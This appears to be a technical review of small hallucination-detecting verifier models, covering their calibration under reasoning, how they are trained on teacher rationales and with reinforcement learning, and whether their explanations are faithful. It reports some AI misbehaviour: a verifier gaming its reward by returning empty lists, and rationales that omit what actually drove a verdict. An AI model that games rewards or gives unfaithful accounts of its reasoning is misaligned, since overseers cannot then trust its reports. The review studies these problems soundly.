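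The eight-billion-parameter Lynx scored 82.9% on HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 answers that the same team assembled, compared with 70.4% for Llama 3 8B before this training. Ravi and colleagues didn't train a label-only version, so nobody knows how much of the 12.5-point gain came from the rationales. Four of the six datasets in HaluBench also supplied the training examples, and GPT-4o made many of the unsupported test answers in the same way as those used in training.

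Chegini and colleagues scored both modes by the probability of the verdict token. In direct mode, they supplied the beginning of the answer and read off the probabilities of PASS and FAIL. In reasoning mode, they let the model finish its reasoning and then did the same. Neither mode can therefore produce a malformed verdict, which removes one of the doubts about HalluGuard.

They then found the cutoff that flagged at most 1% of the supported answers, and measured the share of unsupported answers flagged at that cutoff. They repeated this for higher limits. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two rows are for Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on about 128,000 examples of safe and unsafe text with rationales.

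| Model and mode | Accuracy at usual cutoff | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 3% | At 5% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B, reasoning | 83.0 | 35.4 | 53.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 |
| Lynx-8B, direct | 71.9 | 46.5 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 71.6 |
| Lynx-70B, reasoning | 86.5 | 52.7 | 63.2 | 68.5 | 81.1 |
| Lynx-70B, direct | 76.4 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| Safety classifier, reasoning | 80.6 | 13.8 | 32.2 | 46.0 | – |
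| Safety classifier, direct | 76.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 62.6 | – |

In all three models, reasoning raises accuracy but lowers the share of errors caught at the 1% limit. For the safety classifier, that share falls by almost two thirds. Lynx-8B catches more errors with reasoning only when the limit is 5% or higher.

If Lynx-8B's average rates held for RAGTruth's 1,266 unsupported claims, it would catch about 590 in direct mode and 450 in reasoning mode, with about 150 false alarms in either mode. Those rates are probably optimistic for RAGTruth. Of the 160 unsupported RAGTruth answers in HaluBench, Lynx-8B caught 49 in direct mode and 11 in reasoning mode. These counts are uncertain because the cutoff depends on just seven supported answers, but direct mode was ahead at the 1% limit on all six datasets.

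The results for Lynx-70B are less certain. Its figures for FinanceBench, one of the six datasets, are identical to those for Lynx-8B at every limit, which is probably a copying error. FinanceBench makes up only about 7% of HaluBench, but an error there could still affect the comparison because the two modes of Lynx-70B are about three points apart at the 1% limit.

### How much of the accuracy gain is real?

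Much of Lynx-8B's 11-point accuracy gain from reasoning seems to arise because the cutoff in direct mode was badly placed. In the published figures for HaluEval, which supplies two thirds of HaluBench, reasoning raised accuracy from 72.8% to 84.2%, but both modes ranked the answers equally well. In either mode, a randomly chosen unsupported answer got a higher probability of FAIL than a randomly chosen supported one 90.0% of the time.

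A different cutoff would recover most of the difference. With false alarms at 15%, direct mode catches 79.6% of the unsupported answers in HaluEval. The set has equal numbers of both kinds, so its accuracy would be:

(85.0 + 79.6) ÷ 2 = 82.3%

This is less than two points below reasoning mode. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples could find such a cutoff without retraining.

On other datasets, reasoning improves the ranking. On DROP, which involves counting and arithmetic, Lynx-8B ranks a random pair correctly 67% of the time with reasoning and only 36% of the time without, which is worse than guessing. On FinanceBench, the figures are 74% and 64%. Liu and colleagues also found the largest benefits from reasoning on these two datasets. But with or without reasoning, Lynx-8B catches no more than 8% of the errors in either dataset at the 1% limit, so it is of little use for strict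 checking of financial calculations.

Chegini and colleagues also compared each fine-tuned model with its base model. Fine-tuning raised the share Lynx caught at the 1% limit by 14.5 points in reasoning mode and 17.5 points in direct mode. It lowered the safety classifier's share by 15.7 points in reasoning mode but raised it by 8.2 points in direct mode. Training on rationales can therefore help a verifier that never writes any. Neither comparison included a model trained only on labels, though, so labels alone might have helped as much.

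### Why reasoning makes a verifier too sure

Chegini and colleagues attribute the losses at strict limits to overconfidence. In direct mode, the safety classifier gave many of its verdicts, often including its mistakes, a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. In reasoning mode, most probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for wrong verdicts. A higher cutoff can remove a false alarm with a probability of 0.6, but removing one with a probability of 0.99 would also remove most of the correct flags.

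To see how this happens, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after every token and made the model give a verdict. For one harmless prompt, the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily towards 100%.

The averages exaggerate the effect somewhat. They include only cases that ended as false alarms, so the final probability had to be above 50%, and this selection alone likely produced some of the rise. But selection can't explain a rise to near certainty, or the extreme probabilities across the whole test set.

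A little probability theory shows why reasoning would have this effect. A verifier in reasoning mode could write many different rationales for the same claim. Its overall probability for a verdict y, given the document and claim x, is an average over all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

The sum runs over every rationale r that the verifier might write. If seven out of ten rationales would conclude that the claim is unsupported and three that it is supported, the overall probability of "unsupported" is about 0.7, which reflects the verifier's uncertainty fairly well. But in use the verifier writes only one rationale, and the verdict token mostly repeats its conclusion. The measured probability of "unsupported" is therefore close to 1 seven times out of ten and close to 0 the other three times, so it no longer reflects that uncertainty.

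If this explanation is right, agreement between the answers reached after several rationales should be a better measure of confidence than the probability of the answer after one. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this in models that answer questions about images. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Reasoning made the token probabilities worse calibrated in most tests, but made agreement between repeated answers better calibrated in all sixteen tests that allowed a comparison.

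Asking the model how confident it is works poorly. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, rate its confidence in its safety verdicts from 0 to 100. With reasoning, using these ratings caught 15.5% of unsafe texts at the 1% limit, compared with 16.8% for token probabilities. Without reasoning, the figures were 10.0% and 30.6%. The researchers suggest that models use too few distinct numbers for a fine cutoff.

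Two 2026 papers on safety filters conclude that reasoning isn't worthwhile, but for different reasons. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) supports the overconfidence explanation. In a filter for images and text, 99.8% of the scores after reasoning were at zero or one, and the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it caught) at the 1% limit. A label-only filter had a calibration error of only 4.3%.

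*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues instead that the model settles its verdict before it starts to write. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, put the probability of harm at 0.67 both early in the reasoning and just before the verdict. Confidence in the output could still rise, because the probe and the verdict token measure different things. But reasoning can change verdicts in some models. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it passed 705 of those texts but flagged 63 safe ones that it had passed when answering directly.

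### CovidQA and the case for averaging

Reasoning can also help when the limit on false alarms is strict. At a 1% false-alarm rate on CovidQA, a set of questions about scientific articles on the coronavirus, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues point out that its false-alarm rate with reasoning was only 2.4% at the usual cutoff. There were few confident mistakes to remove, so the cutoff didn't have to rise much to reach 1%.

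Four other models used without fine-tuning also caught more with reasoning on CovidQA at this limit. Lynx-8B caught less with reasoning (57.4%) than without it (68.8%). Its false-alarm rate at the usual cutoff was 4.2%, somewhat higher than QwQ-32B's. A developer would have to measure both modes on their own kind of documents, because a verifier's overall accuracy doesn't show which mode is better at a strict limit.

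A simple remedy is to run both modes and average their probabilities. Suppose reasoning mode gives two claims a 0.99 probability of being unsupported, but only one of them is. If direct mode gives 0.8 to the unsupported claim and 0.3 to the supported one, the averages are about 0.90 and 0.65, and a cutoff between them separates the two claims. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B caught 79.2% of unsupported claims with averaging, more than with either mode alone.

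Averaging the two modes doesn't always beat the better one. Qwen2.5-32B caught 24.1% of unsafe text with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% with the average. Its accuracy at the usual cutoff was slightly higher with averaging than with either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues don't report averaged results for Lynx, so it is unclear how well averaging works for a verifier trained on rationales.

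Telling the models to flag a text only when their confidence was high (90%, for example) helped in reasoning mode. It raised QwQ-32B's share on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct mode still did better overall.

### What does the reasoning cost?

Written reasoning is slow to generate because a model produces its output one token at a time, while it can read a document's tokens in parallel. IBM publishes a sample in which Granite Guardian checks a claim against a short passage about an Andy Warhol film. The claim gives the wrong date for the film's first screening. The model copies the relevant sentences, compares the dates and identifies the wrong words in the claim. Its reasoning is about 160 words long, or roughly 230 tokens.

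Suppose the document, claim and instructions come to 600 tokens, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Taking the cost of one input token as the unit, a single check costs:

| Method | Calculation | Cost | Relative to direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mode | 600 + 5 × 1 | 605 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning mode | 600 + 5 × 231 | 1,755 | 2.9 |
| Average of both modes | 605 + 1,755 | 2,360 | 3.9 |
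| Average over ten rationales | 600 + 10 × 5 × 231 | 12,150 | 20.1 |

The last row assumes that the software reads the document once and reuses the result. The short biography in *MiniCheck* needs 130 to 205 checks, so reasoning mode would generate 30,000 to 47,000 tokens to verify about 130 words.

The cost ratio depends heavily on the lengths of the input and the reasoning. With 6,000 input tokens, reasoning mode costs only 1.2 times as much as direct mode. With a short document and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it costs more than nine times as much. Users also wait longer. At 100 tokens a second, the 230 tokens take over two seconds, a noticeable delay if a chatbot must finish the check before showing an answer.

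Writing out the reasoning may be worth the extra computation if a person will read it. HalluGuard is designed for banks and other companies that need to justify their decisions, and its developers had GPT-4o rate its justifications on RAGTruth. On scales from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.36 for relevance, 4.27 for coherence and 4.51 for consistency. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the answers HalluGuard learned from, scored almost the same, and Qwen3-0.6B scored between 3.58 and 3.72. The developers report no human check of these ratings, which measure the plausibility of the justifications rather than their faithfulness.

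However, a verifier can explain its verdict without reasoning first. HalluGuard writes its justification after the verdict, so direct mode provides one too. A verifier could also check every claim in direct mode and use reasoning mode only for the claims it flags. If it flagged 15% of claims, as HalluGuard did on RAGTruth, the example would average about 870 units per claim, half as many as reasoning about every claim. The reviewer would still get an explanation for every flag, and if reasoning mode gave the opposite verdict, that would warn the reviewer that the flag might be a false alarm.

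## What kind of explanations should a small verifier learn from?

A small verifier should probably learn from short rationales that contain the deciding evidence and few irrelevant checks. The support for this is indirect, because most experiments that vary the rationales use mathematics, question answering or fake news instead of claims paired with a document. These experiments also suggest that the content of a rationale matters most when a problem takes many steps. Some verifiers learned to reason without a teacher, but this improved how well they located errors without improving their verdicts.

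### Teachers that check too much

A stronger teacher can write worse training rationales. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label news stories and social-media posts as real or fake. This task, misinformation detection, differs from claim verification because the model gets no source document and has to rely on what it already knows and how plausible the text sounds.

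The researchers found that strong reasoning models run many checks and tend to answer "fake" if any single check fails, which they call over-verification. In one example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b concluded that a news article about coral bleaching was probably fake because a figure of 99.7% seemed extreme and the phrase "very very severe" was informal.

This bias can be strong. On a test with 500 real and 500 fake stories, the published scores imply that gpt-oss-120b called about 350 of the real stories fake, while catching about 430 of the fake ones. Llama 3.1 70B, which writes fewer checks, had the opposite bias. It called about 10 real stories fake but caught fewer than 150 of the fake ones.

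Extra checks are risky because each one is another chance to reject a genuine story. If a model wrongly fails 3% of its checks on genuine material, and the mistakes are independent, it rejects 14% of genuine stories with five checks and 46% with twenty.

The same arithmetic applies to claim verification, where one unsupported fact does make the whole claim unsupported. ThinknCheck also flagged too many supported claims as unsupported when its rationales were longest. But over-verification may be milder in claim verification, because a verifier with a document can check a figure against it instead of judging whether the figure sounds extreme.

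Keeping only the rationales that reach the right verdict doesn't remove the bias, and it also skews the labels. If gpt-oss-120b made errors at the same rates on a balanced training set, about three quarters of the remaining rationales would be about fake stories. The student would then learn from skewed labels as well as overlong rationales. Developers can avoid the skew by rebalancing the labels after filtering.

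### Which steps does the verdict depend on?

Wang and colleagues tried to select better rationales by measuring what each step contributes. They collected 316,000 labelled claims and had three Qwen models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, each write a rationale for every claim. They then selected 200,000 of the roughly 598,000 rationales that had the right verdict and passed basic checks.

To measure a step's contribution, they delete it and see how much less probable the verdict becomes to the small model:

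contribution = log p(verdict | claim, whole rationale) − log p(verdict | claim, rationale without the step)

They call a rationale unnecessary if many of its steps contribute nothing, and insufficient if too few of its steps are useful. Here is an invented example for the claim that the library repairs will take six months, where the whole rationale gives "unsupported" a probability of 0.90:

| Step | Probability without it | Contribution |
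|---|---|---|
| The document gives eight weeks | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| The claim gives six months | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| The library is on Marlow Street | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Building work often overruns | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The necessity score is the average contribution (or zero, if the average is negative) times the share of steps that do not have a negative contribution. Here that is 0.125 × ¾, or 0.094. The sufficiency score compares the three strongest steps with the whole rationale:

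sufficiency = log p(verdict | claim, three strongest steps) − log p(verdict | claim, whole rationale)

The combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). In the example, the three strongest steps alone give a probability of 0.92, so sufficiency is 0.02 and the combined score is 0.092.

This formula oddly gives higher scores to rationales whose best steps are not enough by themselves. If the three strongest steps gave a probability of only 0.70, sufficiency would fall to −0.25 and the combined score would rise to 0.118. Wang and colleagues say they want to discourage rationales that are easy to compress, but they also write that a good rationale should contain a compact set of steps that supports the verdict on its own.

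Their other score compares different teachers' rationales for the same claim. It groups the steps into perspectives, such as the reliability of the source, and is meant to favour perspectives that several teachers use and that affect the verdict. In the published formula, however, every perspective lowers a rationale's total. A perspective that all the teachers use but that doesn't affect the verdict lowers the total by about 0.69, far more than the 0.09 that the example gained for necessity and sufficiency. If the code follows the formula, the filter may mostly select short rationales.

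The researchers' evidence against ordinary rationales is also weaker than it looks. They report that 43% of the steps in rationales with right verdicts contributed negatively. But most contributions were close to zero, and a step with no real effect will score slightly below zero about half the time. The share was also nearly the same, 42%, in rationales with wrong verdicts.

The filtered rationales did produce better students. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over four test sets, calculated here from the published scores.

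| Training data | Examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered by necessity and sufficiency | 200,000 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| Three Qwen teachers, right verdicts | 598,000 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 202,000 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B alone | 197,000 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 200,000 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 180,000 | 66.2 | 64.0 |
| Labels only | 316,000 | 58.3 | 52.2 |

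Filtering the rationales added 7.3 points for the larger student and 4.4 for the smaller one, compared with training on the unfiltered set. But the unfiltered set is a poor baseline, since both students learned better from one of its three parts than from the whole. Compared with the best single teacher, which supplied about the same number of examples, filtering added about four points for the larger student and three for the smaller one. Another useful control would be to train on the shortest correct rationale for each claim.

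The gap of 25 to 30 points over labels alone is not a credible measure of what rationales add, because something went wrong with the label-only training, as probably also happened in *ThinknCheck*. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 67.3% before any training, and training on labels made it much worse. On one test set, where two thirds of the claims are real, the label-trained model scored 36.0%, close to the 33.3% it would get by answering "fake" every time.

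The students still didn't reason accurately after training on the filtered rationales. For example, the four-billion-parameter student labeled the coral article real, but its rationale linked the events to 2016 and 2017. That test set, however, contains only material published since January 2024.

### Short rationales for small students

Small models may also have trouble learning from long reasoning, even when it is good. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B. They also compared solutions from a teacher model with 72 billion parameters with solutions from one with three billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for eight of the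 ten trained models.

| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
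| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All students with three billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and all larger students did better with long ones. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The effect of the teacher's size is less clear. Both three-billion-parameter students learned slightly more from the larger teacher. The 0.8-point difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B is tiny, since one of the five tests has only 30 problems and a single answer there changes the average by 0.7 points.

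The researchers suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow the long solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than the general version. They also found that training on long solutions mostly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but". A small model may therefore pick up a strong reasoner's style without its skill.

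A few long solutions can still help. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 when trained on short solutions alone. The same mix raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 33.1 to 35.1.

These results favour a teacher that answers in a few sentences over one that reconsiders its answer for several pages when the verifier has one billion parameters. Longer rationales might be worth trying with eight billion, but checking a claim rarely takes as many steps as solving a competition problem. Li, Yue and colleagues also didn't compare training on either kind of solution with training on answers alone.

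A reading task produced a contrary result. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models on questions about which events in a list of dated facts overlapped. They used rationales from DeepSeek's R1, GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of those rationales, and short rationales generated by rules. R1's long rationales gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, improved the most.

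The same R1 rationales were the hardest for people to follow. In a study with 100 participants, they scored 3.3 out of 5 for helping the reader understand the answer, while the rule-based ones scored 4.9. A developer who wants both accuracy and readable explanations may therefore need different text for each purpose.

### Does the reasoning have to be right?

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the content of a rationale has to be correct. Their rule-based rationales give the type of question and the fact in the text that answers it. For the incorrect version, they replaced both with wrong ones but kept the right answer. They trained models on the three datasets below, where the model answers a question from a given text. The scores are accuracy (%).

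| Model and dataset | Answers only | Correct rationales | Incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

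Training on correct rationales beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows. It beat training on answers alone in only two, and in one of those the answer-only score of 3.4% looks like the result of a failed run. So correct rationales gave little benefit here, and incorrect ones often did less harm than expected.

A model trained on rationales that are always wrong can probably learn to ignore them and take the answer directly from the text. A model trained on correct rationales learns to rely on them, so mistakes in the rationales it writes are more likely to make its answers wrong. After training on correct rationales, Qwen3-1.7B identified the question type correctly only 47% of the time on CoTemp QA.

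The measurements have a problem, though. Even after training on incorrect rationales, the two smaller models scored 57% and 74% for citing the right fact on CoTemp QA. Either many of the "wrong" facts in the training data were not wrong, or the scoring was too lenient.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, though on a task further from verification. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems, for which a program can check every step. Some models learned from correct rationales, some from rationales with a scrambled opening, and some from rationales for a different problem. The training problems had up to 15 operations. The table gives accuracy (%). Always answering zero would score about 15%.

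| Training rationales | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From a different problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on other problems' rationales answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, compared with 88% for the model trained without rationales, so the irrelevant rationales were slightly harmful. Correct content made a very large difference on long problems. Lightly scrambling the rationales did no damage, perhaps because the numbers were still there and the later sentences were intact.

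The models trained on irrelevant rationales still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. Most claims take no more than four steps to check, so mistakes in the training rationales may matter little for ordinary claims and much more for claims that combine many facts or involve calculation. The analogy is loose because these models were trained only on arithmetic problems, while a verifier also has general language training.

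*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written reasoning with a wrong final answer can be better training material than correct reasoning written by people, and attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the student would write. A wrong solution in mathematics can contain many sound steps before a mistake at the end. A rationale that reaches the wrong verdict on a claim is riskier, because there are only two possible verdicts and the student would learn the opposite of the right one.

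Developers still have reason to check their training rationales. The corrupted rationales in the experiments by Bhambri and colleagues were all wrong, while a real teacher is wrong some of the time and sounds equally convincing either way. A student can't learn to ignore only the bad rationales if nothing distinguishes them. Checking the verdict also becomes less effective as examples get harder. In tests by Puduppully and colleagues, the model trained on correct rationales gave invalid derivations for 0.5% of its right answers to 15-operation problems and 31.6% of its right answers to 23-operation problems.

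*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) uses a more realistic design, again in mathematics. It varies the share of corrupted training examples from 10% to 100% and corrupts the reasoning and the answer separately. Applying this design to documents and claims would show what share of bad rationales a verifier can tolerate in its training data.

### Learning to reason without a teacher

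Reinforcement learning can train a verifier to reason without teacher-written rationales. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) from Apple and National Taiwan University used it to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on RAGTruth, without any example rationales. Their method, RL4HS, has the model reason step by step and then list the exact unsupported passages in an answer.

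Reasoning barely helped the untrained seven-billion-parameter model when it made one attempt. Over many attempts, however, its best answer was much better with reasoning than without, so reinforcement learning could make the good attempts more common.

The reward is an F1 score that measures how well the listed passages overlap with the human-marked ones, character by character. In "The council expects the repairs to take six months", the unsupported part is "six months", which has 10 characters. If the model lists "take six months", which has 15, it has found everything, but only two thirds of what it listed is right:

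reward = 2 × (10/15 × 10/10) ÷ (10/15 + 10/10) = 0.8

If nothing is unsupported and the model lists nothing, the reward is 1.

The supervised versions in the table learned to list the passages directly, with no reasoning. The last column measures only whether the model correctly decided if an answer contained anything unsupported.

| Model | Training | F1 for exact passages | F1 for yes-or-no verdict |
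|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None, with reasoning | 16.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised, no reasoning | 50.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL4HS | 55.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None, with reasoning | 27.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Supervised, no reasoning | 55.4 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RL4HS | 58.3 | 78.0 |

RL4HS was better at finding the exact passages, by 5.8 and 2.9 points, but for the verdict it was no better than supervised training without reasoning. Su and colleagues did not train a supervised version with rationales, so their comparison also can't separate the benefit of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

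Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) supply that missing version in *SOPO*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write several responses for each of 5,090 RAGTruth examples, kept the most accurate responses and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on them. They then continued training the model in various ways on the other 10,000 examples.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | F1 for exact passages | F1 for yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|
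| Gemini's rationales | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning with a teacher's hints | 63.3 | 84.8 |
| Then rationales from an 80-billion-parameter model | 50.1 | 79.1 |

Training on about 5,000 good rationales was enough to match every later version on the verdict. Ordinary reinforcement learning added only 1.5 points for locating exact passages. Reasoning isn't essential for locating them. Dong and colleagues list a score of 58.9 for LettuceDetect-Large, a classifier that labels each token and writes no rationale.

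In the last row, training on poor rationales lowered both scores. The 80-billion-parameter teacher wrote them with access to the list of unsupported passages, which may have been the problem, as in the disease-prediction experiment. But this teacher was also weak at the task, scoring only 39.9 for exact passages by itself, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

The same model was much more useful as a source of hints. When the student made a mistake during reinforcement learning, the teacher's hint included a comment on its reasoning and a guiding question, but not the answer. Hints that revealed the answer lowered the score for exact passages from 63.3 to 61.7. With a four-billion-parameter teacher, the same size as the student, the score was still 62.2. On LLM-AggreFact, the student trained with hints had a balanced accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary reinforcement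 learning.

### Why did a simple reward fail at one billion parameters?

Rao and colleagues got a worse model when they used reinforcement learning on an untrained one-billion-parameter verifier and rewarded it for its format and verdict. One difference from RL4HS is that guessing a yes-or-no verdict earns the full reward half the time. RL4HS rewards a model for listing the right words in an unsupported answer, which is much harder to do by luck, so the model has more to gain from comparing the answer with the document.

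Another possible cause is how GRPO decides which answers to the same prompt to make more likely. It gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same number has no effect on the advantages, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. Su and colleagues encountered this problem when their model increasingly returned empty lists. An empty list received the full reward on every supported answer, while a badly placed passage in an unsupported answer received no more than an empty list. Changing the reward for empty lists could not correct this, so they halved the advantages for supported answers. Recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, and F1 from 54.2 to 55.9. Dong and colleagues saw almost no gain from the same fix, 60.4 compared with 60.2.

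This may explain why Rao and colleagues' verifier drifted towards YES despite the extra weight on unsupported claims. All the answers in a group are about the same claim, so the weight multiplies their verdict rewards equally. If their variant of GRPO still divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the weight would have cancelled out whenever all five answers had the right format. It would be simple to try applying the weight to the advantages instead.

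Model size may be part of the explanation too. The smallest successful student in these experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of *SOPO*, started from teacher-written rationales, while Yang and colleagues improved a seven-billion-parameter model with only a right-or-wrong reward. Liu and colleagues also rewarded their four-billion-parameter verifier for locating unsupported sentences, and it scored 2.4 points higher on average than Lynx-8B, which learned from GPT-4o's rationales. These two verifiers had different starting models and training data, so the reward may not explain the difference in scores.

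A reward based on the listed passages also does little to make the rationale readable or correct. In one example from Su and colleagues, the trained model read a closing time of 23:00 as 9 p.m. and flagged a correct statement that the venue closed at 11 p.m. In another, it correctly flagged a restaurant's "catering services", but its explanation was mostly speculation about a typing error. If people will read the rationales, developers need a teacher or a reward that also scores the explanation.

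## Do the explanations show how the verdict was reached?

Nobody has shown that the explanations reveal how the verdict was reached. No published study appears to have run the standard faithfulness tests on a small document-reading verifier trained on rationales. Tests on related models suggest that a written rationale often influences the verdict but can leave out what led the model to it.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

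Suppose a verifier flags the claim "The council expects the repairs to take six months" and explains that the library document says eight weeks. The verdict is correct and the explanation is plausible. But suppose the verifier had learned to flag any duration given in months, and would have flagged this claim even if the document had said six months. The explanation would then be true but unfaithful to how the verifier reached its verdict.

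A bad explanation can also be faithful. The verifier might wrongly pass the claim because most of the claim's words appear in the document, and give that overlap as its reason. The reason is poor, but the explanation accurately describes how the verdict was reached. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* that such explanations are useful to developers because they show why a model went wrong.

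People's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to its faithfulness. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their answers by editing the input so that their answers would change. One type of prompt tended to produce edits close to the evidence that human annotators had marked, but those edits were not always the most faithful.

### Why imitation gives no guarantee

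Fine-tuning on rationales makes the student model more likely to produce the teacher's words. The loss doesn't depend on which internal computation produces those words, or on whether the student uses them to reach its verdict. The student learns to write explanations like the teacher's, which didn't describe how the student works.

The explanation may not show how the teacher reached its verdict either. A teacher that has seen the label can work backwards from it, as GPT-4o could when it wrote the rationales for Lynx. *JPO* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to predict criminal judgments, reports this problem in early experiments. The teacher saw both the case and the court's decision, and it produced "backward, label-first explanations".

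Experiments outside claim verification show that a model's explanation can be only loosely connected to how it reached its answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) trained a model to name the facial movements behind an emotion. When the researchers removed one of those movements from the model's internal state, the model dropped it from the explanation only 6% of the time. The model was mostly naming movements that usually occur together.

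Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained a small model to explain computer code and then make a claim about it. As the model wrote each explanation, a simple classifier could recover the correct claim from the model's internal state 98.6% of the time. Yet the explanations were fluent descriptions of unrelated algorithms, so the correct information was present in the internal state but missing from the text.

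Teaching a model about its own behaviour may not be enough to make its explanations faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), fine-tuning improved a model's predictions of which factors influenced its answers, raising their correlation with the factors' actual influence from near zero to over 0.66. But the model didn't become better at mentioning those factors in its explanations.

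### Four tests on one claim

Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they change something and see whether the verdict changes. Take the claim "The roof work should be finished before May", which the library document supports. A verifier might write:

> The library closed on 3 March. The council expects the work to take eight weeks. Eight weeks after 3 March is 28 April. That is before May, so the document supports the claim. Verdict: Yes.

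One test is to cut the rationale short after each sentence and make the verifier give its verdict immediately. If it answers Yes before writing anything, it didn't need the text to reach that verdict. The text may still be true, because the model may have done the same calculation internally. If the verdict changes from No to Yes only after the date calculation, the text probably affected it.

This test can mislead when there are only two verdicts. A verifier that defaults to Yes without a rationale would seem not to need one for any supported claim. It is better to record the probability of each verdict and to report results for supported and unsupported claims separately.

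One test is to insert an error. The tester changes "eight weeks" to "twelve weeks" in the rationale, but not in the document, and lets the verifier continue. Twelve weeks after 3 March is 26 May, so a verifier that follows its rationale should now answer No. If it does, the rationale can determine the verdict. If it still answers Yes, it may be ignoring the rationale, or it may have corrected the error using the document. Correcting the error is desirable in a verifier, so a Yes doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw.

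One test is to add a hint to the prompt, such as "An experienced editor thinks this claim is unsupported." Suppose the verdict changes to No, and the new rationale is that building work often overruns, with no mention of the editor. The rationale has left out something that changed the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the test reveals very little, because there was no influence to report. A rationale that does mention the editor is faithful about that influence but could still omit others.

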